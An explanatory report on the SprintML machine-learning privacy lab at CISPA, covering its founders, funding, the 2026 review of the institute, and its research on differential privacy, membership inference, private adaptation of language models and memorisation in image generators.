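# The SprintML Lab at CISPA: Founding, Funding and Research Agenda

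## What is the SprintML lab, who founded it and who pays for it?

SprintML is a machine-learning research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a public research institute with sites in Saarbrücken and St. Ingbert in Saarland, Germany. The name stands for Secure, Private, Robust, Interpretable and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch founded the group in September 2023 and lead it jointly. It studies harm to the people and organisations behind an AI model. A model may leak personal records from its training data, a rival may copy it without permission, and hospitals that train a model together may expose patient data they meant to keep in-house. The group builds attacks to find out how serious these problems are and defences to limit them.

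### The founders

Both founders came to Saarland after working under Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city.

Dziedzic began his career in databases. His 2024 CV lists degrees from the Warsaw University of Technology, time at the physics laboratory CERN, internships at Microsoft Research and Google, and a doctorate at the University of Chicago from 2015 to 2020. His early Chicago papers are about loading data and moving it between database systems. By the end of the doctorate he had changed fields, and CISPA describes his thesis as being about compressing inputs and models to make neural networks more adaptive and robust. From September 2020 he spent three years as a postdoctoral fellow in Papernot's CleverHans Lab, where he published on model theft and on collaborative learning among parties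 who keep their data private.

According to her *CV*, Boenisch worked on industrial and academic projects in private machine learning at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied and integrated security, from September 2019 to August 2022. During those years she also wrote her doctorate at Freie Universität Berlin, finishing in 2022. She then worked at the Vector Institute from August 2022 to August 2023.

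They were already regular co-authors when they moved. Dziedzic's CV lists eight papers from 2022 and 2023 that they wrote together, on stolen models, leaks in federated learning, private prompts for language models and privacy levels that vary from person to person. These papers cover, in outline, much of the lab's later programme.

In *Our new Faculty*, an interview on CISPA's website (Koltermann, 2023), Boenisch said she learned of the last application round for the centre's tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, from an e-mail by the CISPA researcher Yang Zhang. She had only just started in Canada and had planned to stay at least another year. She and Dziedzic both started their posts at CISPA on 1 September 2023.

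### What they set out to do

Dziedzic gave the fullest account of the lab's purpose to Theobald (2024), in *Our new Faculty*, another CISPA profile. He said SprintML would start from the main problems of the time and then look for solutions, whereas some researchers master one technique and then look for problems that it fits. He named privacy, confidentiality and robustness as the lab's three pillars.

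Privacy protects the person behind a piece of data, including anyone who types into a chatbot, while confidentiality protects the owner of a model. A thief can copy a model to avoid spending the money, computing power and large amount of data needed to train one, or to study the copy and prepare further attacks. A model is robust if it remains stable when someone attacks it or tampers with its data.

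In 2024, Dziedzic's main interest within robustness was collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model or make predictions together but do not want to share their raw data. He compared it to doctors consulting their colleagues. Private data can leak from one participant to another, and a few participants' mistakes can spoil the joint answer. He thought earlier remedies had often addressed only one of these problems or made the models perform much worse. He planned to start from large, openly available models that need only small changes for a specialised field such as medicine, instead of training joint models from scratch.

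Boenisch told Koltermann that many applications of privacy methods set one level of protection for a whole group, such as all the patients in a hospital, although people differ widely in how much protection they need. In *A self-portrayal of GI Junior Fellow Franziska Boenisch*, she divides her research into three lines: finding ways data can leak that nobody has considered yet, explaining why models leak data, and building privacy guarantees that fit each person. Her longer-term plans include work on models that combine text, images and video, where information about one person may be spread over several media, and on conflicts between privacy and other aims such as fairness. She also wants tools that organisations could use to check whether a model complies with data-protection law.

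These are the founders' own descriptions, several of them published by their employer, so they are evidence only of what the founders intend and emphasise. Interpretability is in the lab's name but is not one of Dziedzic's three pillars. It enters mainly through Boenisch's interest in memorisation, a model's retention of individual training examples, which involves looking inside the model for the neurons that hold them.

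### Models, privacy budgets and membership

Much of the lab's recent work concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others then adapt to particular tasks. CISPA's *Privacy4FMS* project page lists GPT and LLaMA, which produce text, and Stable Diffusion, which produces images, as examples. Developers used to train a separate model for each task on data chosen for that task. Building and using a foundation model takes two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on a vast body of uncurated data. In adaptation, the developer or a customer trains it further, or prompts it, with a small and often private dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters. Personal data can enter at either stage, and researchers have shown that models can reproduce individual records from both.

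Differential privacy puts a number on how much a model can give away about one record. It compares two runs of the same training procedure, one on a dataset D and one on a dataset D′ that differs from D in a single record. The procedure, written M, has to involve chance, usually in the form of added noise, so that each run could have ended in many different models, some likelier than others. In the form that Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, use, the requirement is that for every set S of possible results

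Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Adding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.1, and the record makes almost no difference. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which researchers also use in practice. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

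The inequality restricts the difference that one record makes. A model trained under it may still learn that smokers fall ill more often, and may apply this to a smoker who was never in the data. The inequality does not prescribe a method, but two are standard in machine learning. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on every model update and then adds noise. PATE, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains many models on separate private data, adds noise to their votes, and releases only the noisy votes.

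Membership inference is a test for whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The result alone can be damaging. If a clinic for a certain disease trains a model on its patients' files, anyone who learns that a person's file was included also learns that person's diagnosis. People outside the company that built the model can also use the test, for example an author who wants to know whether a developer used a protected text.

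Differential privacy limits how well any such test can perform. If S in the inequality is the set of models for which the tester answers "yes, this record was in the data", then the rate of correct yeses is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and leaving aside δ, the tester can catch at most about 1.1 per cent of the true members at ε = 0.1, which is hardly better than guessing. At ε = 8 the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so the guarantee does not constrain the tester at that false-alarm rate. Real attacks may perform far below the limit, so researchers also run them and measure the result, as the lab did in its 2026 benchmark.

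Boenisch objects that a single ε usually applies to a whole dataset. To respect everyone's wishes, that ε has to satisfy the person who demands the most privacy. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model worse. If each record has its own ε, the data of less worried people can contribute more. How much this improves the model depends on how much people's demands differ and on whether someone finds out what they are.

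### Funding

The lab's core funding is public. Both founders hold posts at CISPA, which belongs to the Helmholtz Association, a group of German research centres that get most of their core funding from the federal government and a smaller part from the states where they are located.

Boenisch also has her own grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for basic research. In *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*, Theobald (2025) announced in September 2025 that Boenisch had won an ERC Starting Grant, a scheme for early-career researchers, worth about €1.5 million over five years. The project, Privacy4FMs ("FMs" stands for foundation models), is number 101220235 in CORDIS, the EU's register of research projects. The grant pays for her team's work on this project and is not general funding for SprintML. She does intend to use it to build up a research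 team, which at roughly €300,000 a year means a handful of people.

The project description on CISPA's website lists three obstacles: researchers understand too little about how pretraining puts private data at risk, no formal guarantee covers pretraining and adaptation together, and current methods of auditing a model (checking it from outside for privacy violations) do not work well.

The project centres on the missing joint guarantee. Suppose a hospital adapts a language model to its letters under differential privacy, with a budget of ε₂. That budget covers only what the model learns during adaptation. If a patient's letter was also in the pretraining data, the model may reveal it however careful the hospital was. If the developer had pretrained the model with its own budget, ε₁, the standard rule for combining two private computations would give this letter a joint budget of at most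 ε₁ + ε₂, while a letter used in only one stage would keep that stage's smaller budget. But developers normally pretrain without differential privacy, so there is no finite ε₁ and the sum provides no guarantee.

Even in this simple case, different records end up with different levels of protection. Real data is harder because a letter may have no exact copy in the pretraining data and still resemble thousands of texts there. Outsiders cannot check this for most large language models, because the developers do not disclose their training data. The central idea of Privacy4FMs is that each data point needs its own level of protection because of such dependencies. Boenisch wants to determine the level each one needs, enforce it, and add up the leakage over both stages to obtain a formal limit.

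This argument for individual guarantees differs from the one she made in 2023, which was that people want different levels of privacy. Here the level depends on where else a person's data, or something like it, has appeared, which the person may not know. The two arguments could lead to opposite levels of protection for the same record, for instance when someone who cares little about privacy has a text that the model is especially likely to expose.

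Boenisch told Theobald that her approach provides, for the first time, a theoretical guarantee over the whole life of a foundation model, and that it makes private pretraining practical without the large losses in quality that earlier methods caused. She said this when the grant was announced, so it is best read as her goal for the five years. As part of the auditing work, she also plans to connect technical measurements, such as an attack's success rate, to privacy risks under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

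Her other awards are small by comparison and also personal. The Werner-von-Siemens-Ring Foundation made her a fellow in 2025, which brings €10,000 and access to the foundation's network, according to *CISPA-Faculty Dr. Franziska Boenisch appointed Werner-von-Siemens-Fellow* (Koltermann, 2025). She became a Junior Fellow of the GI, the German Informatics Society, in 2024. Before she came to CISPA, a Fraunhofer scholarship for women starting research careers supported her from 2019 to 2021.

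### Teaching and recruitment

When Koltermann spoke to her in December 2023, Boenisch was looking for doctoral students, postdocs and interns, and aimed for a team of ten. Teaching is one way to find them. Dziedzic's CV lists a seminar on trustworthy machine learning at Saarland University in the winter of 2023–24 and an advanced lecture course in the summer of 2024 that covered privacy, collaborative learning, model confidentiality, robustness, fairness and governance. Boenisch has taught the mathematics of differential privacy there, and CISPA lists a Busy Beaver Award from the university for that course in 2024.

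The other way is the hackathon, a contest in which teams of students solve programming problems within a time limit. Dziedzic helped organise one in Warsaw in March 2024, with 120 participants and tasks drawn from the lab's research on model theft. The winning team was offered internships at SprintML.

CISPA then took the format across Europe with the European Cybersecurity & AI Hackathon Championship, which it announced as a training ground for young researchers (CISPA, 2025). Dziedzic and Boenisch led the championship, and their teams wrote the tasks and ran the scientific side. The first of six qualifying rounds took place in Paris on 22 and 23 November 2025 (Ebelshäuser, 2025, *Successful Launch of the CISPA European Cybersecurity & AI Hackathon Championship*). Vienna, Stockholm, Munich and Barcelona also held rounds. The last round, in Warsaw, drew nearly 100 students, the most of any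 city, according to CISPA's *Last Stop Before the Finale*.

About 300 people took part, and 17 teams reached the final in Saarland on 2 and 3 July 2026. They had 24 hours to work on problems that closely matched the lab's own research: detecting watermarks in text, telling training data from AI-generated data, and reconstructing data from collaborative learning. The six teams with the highest scores presented their solutions to a jury of CISPA researchers, and a Swedish team won, ahead of two from Poland. Dziedzic told Koltermann (2026), in *Team from Sweden Takes the Title*, that participants had found solutions the organisers had not thought of. G-Research, a quantitative finance firm, and QuantPi, which tests AI systems, provided the prizes, worth €7,200 in total.

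### The 2026 review of CISPA

Two weeks before that final, on 18 June 2026, the business daily Handelsblatt published serious allegations about research security at CISPA, the lab's host institute, according to a parliamentary question from the Greens, *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the centre were alleged to have ties to Chinese universities close to the military, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026). On 22 June the centre's shareholders commissioned an external review and released the founding director, Michael Backes, from operational duties until it ended, a step he supported, according to CISPA's *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026). The reviewers' report was ready by September but remains confidential, according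 to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026). *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) summarises what the German parliament disclosed of it. The reviewers found failings in both research security and management, and said that security-relevant findings could have leaked out at any time, but they could not confirm that any had. This summary names no individual research group. Backes's departure became public on 24 September, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026). In a reply on LinkedIn, he argued that exchanging information within partnerships that scientists have deliberately entered is the chief aim of science and not a breach. The federal government and Saarland are now reorganising the centre, which shifts power from its management to its shareholders and so to politicians. The parliament's research committee discussed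 the affair in October, but none of the discussion was made public, and the opposition criticised the secrecy, as Ronzheimer (2026) reported in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*. The review cost the federal government about €1.7 million, according to a government answer that became public in late November through *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026).

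## How does the lab try to protect the people whose data train a model?

SprintML's work on training data builds on DP-SGD and PATE, the two standard ways to train a model with differential privacy. The founders first changed both methods so that people could have different privacy budgets. They then applied the methods to large language models that another organisation had pretrained. In 2026, the lab measured how well models adapted in this way resist attacks.

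### DP-SGD and PATE step by step

In ordinary training, a program takes a small batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers giving the change to the model that would reduce its error on that record. It then changes the model by the batch's average gradient. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and pull the model far in its own direction, and an attacker may later detect the effect. DP-SGD limits this pull in every round:

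1. The program draws a batch at random, taking each record with probability q.
2. It computes each record's gradient and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed length c, the clip norm.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × c, and divides by the batch size.
4. It changes the model by this noisy average.

For I rounds of training, Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, use the bound

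ε ≤ I · 2q² · α/σ².

This ε belongs to Rényi differential privacy, a variant with an extra parameter α, and a standard formula converts it into the ordinary ε and δ. More noise lowers ε, while more rounds or more frequent sampling raise it. The clip norm does not appear in the bound because the noise grows in proportion to it.

PATE keeps the private data away from the final model. The data's owner splits the records into non-overlapping subsets and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for a set of public examples, and the owner adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winning label. A "student" model then learns from these labeled examples, and the owner releases only the student. Each person's record is in one subset, so it can change at most one teacher's vote, and the noise can hide a difference that small.

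### A budget for each person

Both methods normally give every record the same privacy budget, so it has to be strict enough for the most cautious person. *Have it your way*, which Boenisch and Dziedzic worked on while still in Toronto, offers two ways to give each record its own budget in DP-SGD. Sample varies how often the program draws a record, while Scale varies the clip norm, which limits how much a record can influence an update.

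One of the paper's experiments used CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with three simulated groups of people. The privacy budget (ε) was 1 for 34 per cent of the records, 2 for 43 per cent and 3 for 23 per cent. Standard DP-SGD has to apply ε = 1 to all of them. It draws each record about 30 times in 1,465 rounds and needs a noise multiplier σ of 3.29.

Sample draws the most cautious group's records about 18 times each, the middle group's 32 times and the least cautious group's 45 times, while the average batch size stays the same. Because the cautious records appear less often, a noise multiplier of 1.97 is enough to protect them, and all three groups use up their privacy budgets at the same time. Scale draws everyone's records equally often and adds the same noise to the whole batch, but it limits the groups' gradients to lengths of 0.24, 0.43 and 0.57 instead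 of 0.40 for all, so a cautious person's gradient is smaller relative to the noise.

Accuracy rose from 52.8 per cent with standard DP-SGD to 57.9 with Sample and 58.0 with Scale. When Boenisch and colleagues kept the training settings they had tuned for standard DP-SGD, the gain was only about two points. The rest came from retuning, which at least doubled the length of training. Gains were smaller on easier image tasks, and under one point when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with larger privacy budgets. They took the groups' proportions from earlier research on privacy attitudes because no suitable dataset recorded its own contributors' privacy preferences.

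The different budgets led to different levels of protection in practice. In a membership inference test on a model with two groups, the attack's AUC was 0.537 for records with ε = 10 and 0.581 for records with ε = 20. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record the model was not trained on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Strong protection can also make the model worse for the people who choose it. When every class in CIFAR10 had a budget of 2, the model recognised 55 per cent of the pictures in one class. With a budget of 1 for that class alone, the figure fell to 26 per cent, and with a budget of 3 it rose to 68 per cent. If a minority distrusts hospitals and asks for strict privacy, a hospital's model may work badly for that minority.

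A person's choice of budget may itself reveal private information. People with cancer might ask for more protection than healthy people in the same dataset, so anyone who learned the budget could guess the diagnosis. Boenisch and colleagues reply that only the party training the model needs to know the budgets, and it already has the data. An outsider would have to infer them from the model, which takes a lot of computation and is unreliable. In their own test, they used more than 1,500 extra models and still could not assign individual records to groups without error. Their reply depends on how difficult such attacks were in 2023 and offers no guarantee. An older remedy assigns budgets partly at random, so that a budget no longer proves what someone chose, but then a person who asked for strong protection may get the weakest.

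*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) raises a different problem with Sample: a person's risk depends on other people's choices. In the CIFAR10 experiment, for example, when the share of people with a budget of 1 rose from 34 to 54 per cent, the program drew each of their records more often (q rose from 0.012 to 0.014) and added more noise (σ rose from 1.97 to 2.30). Each person's promised ε and δ still held, but they fix only one point on the curve that describes the whole risk, and the rest of the curve moved. Participants could collude to exploit this, and the stated guarantee would not show the affected person that anything had changed.

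### Private prompts

By 2023, many people adapted language models by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that precedes the actual question, instead of training the models. If the examples are patient letters, the model's answers can expose their contents. Haonan Duan, Dziedzic, Papernot and Boenisch proposed two remedies in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023).

PromptDPSGD works on soft prompts, which are lists of numbers placed in front of the input instead of words. A program finds good numbers by gradient descent, as in model training, and PromptDPSGD uses DP-SGD to make this search private. The model does not change. The method needs the model's gradients, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide.

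To use PromptPATE, a data owner only needs to send prompts to a model and read its answers. The owner spreads the private examples over many prompts, and each prompt turns the same model into a different teacher. The teachers vote on labels for public texts, and the owner adds noise to the vote counts. The public texts and their winning labels then serve as the examples in the final prompt. With GPT-3, the method classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.7 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.147, compared with 95.2 per cent without privacy. Voting suits tasks with only a few possible answers, such as this one.

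PromptPATE protects the private examples from people who use the finished prompt, but not from the company that runs the model, because every teacher's prompt passes through that company's servers.

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard, Boenisch and colleagues, 2024) compared four private methods for closed models with three that train an open model on the data owner's computers. With a local model, neither the training data nor users' questions have to go to an outside provider. All four methods for closed models exposed users' questions to the provider. Three also exposed large parts of the private training data, and the fourth avoided this only by using a local open model. The three methods for open models were more accurate at the same privacy level and cost less to set up and query.

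A hospital that trusts its provider and has a strict contract may not regard the exposure as a leak. It would still have to consider the lower accuracy and higher cost, although those comparisons are based on 2024 models and prices. Hanke and colleagues recommended open models even though closed ones were then better at most tasks. The lab's later benchmark uses only open models, partly because closed ones such as GPT-4 did not offer training with differential privacy.

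### The trouble with "public" pretraining data

All of these adaptation methods start from a model pretrained without differential privacy, usually on text from the web. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised this practice in a 2024 position paper. They argued that text anyone can download may still be private, such as when someone posted it without the subject's consent. Calling the resulting model "private" could therefore mislead people and damage trust in differential privacy. They also doubted that standard tests show much about sensitive fields, since data such as medical records may look unlike anything on the web. The best pretrained models are also often too large for users to run themselves, so using one means sending private data to another company.

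Moving to a local open model answers the last of these objections but not the other two. The lab took up the criticism in *Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations*, the forerunner of its 2026 benchmark. There it asked whether pretraining also weakens the protection of the adaptation data.

### The 2026 benchmark

Marek and colleagues needed models with known pretraining data, which ruled out closed models and some open ones, such as Llama. They tested nine small models: five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, two GPT-Neo models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 2 1B. The Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text and code.

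For the Pile models, they used four adaptation datasets that resembled the pretraining data. One was a set of books that were in the Pile itself. The other three were more books, GitHub code and e-mails from the company Enron, all from the Pile's held-out portion. They also used two datasets that were unlike the Pile: SAMSum, a set of English chat dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia articles.

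They adapted each model in four ways. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and last-layer tuning changes only the final layer. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices, which contain about a million numbers for Pythia 1B. Prefix tuning, which is similar to the soft prompts in PromptDPSGD, trains numbers that go into every layer alongside the input.

The main attack, RMIA, compares the adapted model's error on a text with a reference model's error, and checks whether the difference is unusual compared with other texts. In the strongest form of the attack, the reference is a "shadow" model that the attacker adapts in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. A weaker attacker has only the original pretrained model as a reference. The table shows the AUC of the strongest form against Pythia 1B, averaged over datasets.

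| Adaptation method | Like the Pile, ε = 8 | Unlike the Pile, ε = 8 | Like the Pile, ε = 0.1 | Unlike the Pile, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Last-layer tuning | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The attack was almost perfect without differential privacy, scoring 1.00 and 0.98. Marek and colleagues conclude that adaptation data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data, even if the two do not overlap. At ε = 8, the attack scored 0.76 on books from the Pile and 0.77 on held-out books, so exact overlap made no visible difference.

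For Pythia 1B, the evidence that resemblance matters is weaker than it looks from the averages. Most of the gap between like and unlike data at ε = 8 comes from prefix tuning, and with last-layer tuning, unlike data scored higher. Without prefix tuning, the averages would be about 0.74 for like data and 0.76 for unlike data. The SAMSum dialogues also scored 0.78, the same as the average for like data, so the lower score for unlike data comes from the German articles alone. The other models give the conclusion more support, since like data had the higher average in seven of the nine models, all except GPT-Neo 1.3B and OLMo 1B.

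The attacker's knowledge mattered far more. When the attack used the original Pythia 1B as the reference model, the scores at ε = 8 fell to 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for dissimilar data. An attack with no reference model scored 0.51.

The lab also planted "canaries", strings of odd tokens, in 1 per cent of the adaptation texts and scored how likely the model was to produce them compared with 256 similar strings it had not been trained on. At ε = 8 the scores were mostly close to the chance level of about 1.44. After full fine-tuning on similar data, however, the average score for random canaries was 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1, which is supposed to be much safer.

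LoRA gave the best balance between privacy and quality. On GitHub code, LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted about equally well, but the attack scored 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. Training settings also changed the risk at the same ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) also warns that the usual practice of tuning DP-SGD for the best performance at a fixed budget often makes privacy worse in practice.

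The lab advises using very small privacy budgets, below ε = 0.1, but even at 0.1, adapting Pythia 1B made it worse at predicting held-out text from the adaptation dataset than it had been before. This happened with all six datasets and all four methods, though the decline ranged from slight to large. Marek and colleagues chose settings to make the methods comparable, not to minimize error, so other settings might give better results.

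### Scores above the theoretical ceiling

The results at ε = 0.1 have a more basic problem, which appears in a calculation of the author's own that is not in the benchmark paper. Differential privacy limits an attacker's correct "yes" answers to e^ε times the false ones, leaving δ aside. The same rule holds for "no" answers. Together, the two limits cap the AUC at

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) and *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) derive the same upper limit on an attack's accuracy when members and non-members are equally common. At ε = 8 the limit is above 0.999, so it rules out nothing. At ε = 0.1 it is about 0.525, but the reported averages are higher, at 0.64 and 0.61. For full fine-tuning on GitHub code, the score was 0.80 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.78 at ε = 8.

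The scores exceed the cap only when the attacker has a shadow model, and stay near 0.51 when the original model is the reference. The attacker's extra knowledge cannot explain the excess, because differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever the attacker knows. Overlap with the pretraining data does not explain it either, because scores for the German articles and the chat dialogues also exceed the cap.

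If the guarantee concerned replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, ε could double, but the cap would rise only to 0.55. Reaching 0.64 through δ would require a δ of about 0.13, while researchers normally choose something like 0.00001. The unit of privacy is a more plausible explanation. The guarantee covers one chunk of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer document has weaker protection. An attack on documents of about six chunks could reach 0.64 without violating the guarantee, but nothing in the paper indicates that the lab tested anything longer than a chunk.

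The way the attack was measured may also partly explain the score. Marek and colleagues report the best score from a search over attack settings, which raises the result, and they do not report δ, the number of records tested or error bars. But the weaker form of RMIA scored only 0.51, so the search alone probably did not add 0.1. The shadow model may also have been trained on the texts that served as non-members, in which case the attack could partly be detecting what the shadow model had seen. This effect would be limited if the shadow model was trained with the same small ε.

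Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the excess. Either the training did not deliver the stated guarantee, or the test overstates the leakage. Either problem would also cast doubt on the shadow-model scores at ε = 8, where there is no useful cap to check them against. The scores that use the original model as the reference stay within the cap at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 they still show more leakage from similar data, but only slightly (0.55 against 0.51).

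### Private pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini's first objection would be much weaker if developers pretrained their models with differential privacy. Google did this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and found no sign that the model had memorised its training text.

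Such a model has the finite pretraining budget that Boenisch's Privacy4FMs project needs. If a hospital adapted VaultGemma with a budget of 1, a letter that appeared once in pretraining and once in adaptation would have a joint budget of at most 3, provided that both guarantees covered the whole letter. The limit would not cover a fact about a patient that appeared in many sequences. Google itself found that VaultGemma was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier, so a hospital would lose far more quality by using it than by privately adapting an ordinary open model.

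## How does the lab find out what a model has memorised and which data trained it?

In some papers, SprintML researchers measure how strongly a model memorises individual training examples. In others, they test whether a developer trained a model on someone's data, such as a photographer's archive.

### Measuring memorisation in encoders

An encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers that other models can use. Developers usually train encoders on data without human labels, which is called self-supervised learning. This made memorisation hard to measure, because the established definition is based on how much a model's prediction of an example's label depends on having trained on that example.

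Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, replaced the label with something that all self-supervised methods have in common. Training pushes the encoder to give similar numbers to altered versions of the same picture, for example two different crops. If an encoder does this much better for a picture it trained on than it would have done otherwise, it has memorised the picture. The score for a picture x is

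m(x) = E[d(g(x′), g(x″))] − E[d(f(x′), f(x″))].

Here f is an encoder trained with x and g is one trained without it. The two altered versions of the picture are x′ and x″, and d is the distance between their lists of numbers. E is the average over random alterations and over the encoders that the same training could have produced. A picture that resembles many others gets a low score, because g handles it almost as well as f.

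Training separate encoders for every picture would take far too much computation, so Wang and colleagues left out thousands at once. In their main experiment on CIFAR10, f and g shared 40,000 training pictures, and each was also trained on 5,000 that the other never saw. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.31 for the pictures only f had seen, −0.31 for those only g had seen and almost exactly 0 for the shared ones. Pictures that neither encoder had seen should also have averaged 0 but averaged 0.10, so a small positive score for a single picture is weak evidence that it was memorised. Unusual pictures scored highest. Memorisation kept rising with longer training after accuracy had levelled off.

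Wang and colleagues then removed the most memorised pictures from the training data and trained again. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random pictures, even on tasks with other kinds of pictures. The gap was modest in the test for which they give exact figures. An encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 45.4 at outlining objects in scenes, compared with 44.4 when trained without 20,000 random pictures and 43.8 without the 20,000 most memorised ones.

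They conclude that encoders need memorisation to do well on later tasks. The removal experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the most memorised pictures are also the most unusual. Removing them makes the training data less varied, and that could be what hurts performance. Training with differential privacy avoids this problem by keeping all the pictures and limiting what the encoder can retain of each. At ε = 20 the memorisation score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and accuracy from 69 to 54 per cent, and at ε = 8 they fell to 0.11 and 34 per cent. But the added noise disturbs everything the encoder learns, and CIFAR10 is too small for the large batches that private training normally uses. Memorisation and performance clearly fall together in these experiments, but neither experiment isolates memorisation as the cause.

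### Where an image generator keeps its copies

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's prompt. The same prompt normally gives a different picture each time because the starting noise is different. For some prompts, however, version 1.4 repeatedly produces the same training picture.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the layers that feed the prompt into the image for the neurons responsible for copying, using 500 prompts known to trigger it. Their method, NeMo, switches off neurons that react unusually to such a prompt, adding more until the copying stops. It then switches them back on one at a time and selects only those whose return restarts the copying.

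Very few neurons were left, with a median of four for prompts that produce exact copies and 21 for prompts that copy only a picture's general layout. For 28 of the exact copies, a single neuron was enough. Switching off these neurons cut the median similarity to the original picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons left it at 0.80. The model's other pictures stayed about as good as before, even with 750 neurons off. Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that a developer could delete the neurons and release the model without further safeguards against copying.

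A year later, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers and a new co-author, Antoni Kowalczuk, found that this was wrong. Before an image generator uses a prompt, a separate program turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that anyone with a copy of the model can change. The researchers adjusted the embedding in 50 small steps, each meant to bring the output closer to a known training picture.

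After NeMo was applied, the original prompts still reproduced 20 per cent of the memorised pictures, while the adjusted embeddings reproduced 99 per cent. Wanda, a rival method that deletes individual connections instead of whole neurons, reduced copying to zero with the original prompts, but the adjusted embeddings still reproduced 72 per cent of the pictures.

Such a search can also force out almost any picture that the model has not memorised, but this takes more than 500 steps. Within 50 steps, it produced at most 2 per cent of these pictures, whereas a single step was enough to produce 73 per cent of the memorised ones after NeMo was applied.

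Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested whether a memorised picture is stored in a fixed place in the model. They started the search from 100 random embeddings, and all of them led to the same picture but stayed scattered. Inside the model, these embeddings produced activity about as varied as that from 100 prompts for different memorised pictures. NeMo and Wanda picked out different connections depending on which embedding they started from.

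The two papers' measurements are more compatible than their conclusions. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already written that the neurons they found trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. Deleting the neurons therefore blocks the usual route from prompt to picture but leaves other routes open. That may be enough for a website where people can only type prompts, but not for a model that anyone can download or for a developer who has promised to delete a picture. However, the search needs the picture itself as a target, so it is better at proving that a known picture is still in the model than at revealing pictures the attacker has never seen.

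To remove the memorised pictures properly, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that triggered a copy and trained the model to produce a similar but different picture in response. After five passes through the training data, the search recovered only 2 per cent of the pictures, with no loss in general image quality. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it recovered 6 per cent. Fine-tuning with LoRA instead of updating the whole model did not work. Developers have to know which pictures the model memorised before they can use this method. The 2 per cent figure also comes from the same kind of search that the training was designed to defeat, so a different attack might recover more.

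Even a model that has memorised nothing can harm people's privacy in ways that removing training examples would not prevent. Its provider can store what users type, an assistant with access to someone's e-mail can pass on details to the wrong person, and a model can guess from seemingly harmless posts where people live or what illness they have.

### Testing a whole dataset at once

Models never reproduce most of their training data verbatim, so people who suspect that a developer used their work need other evidence. Membership inference, which tests one record at a time, works poorly for this because large language models usually see each text only once among trillions of words, and one paragraph leaves hardly any trace.

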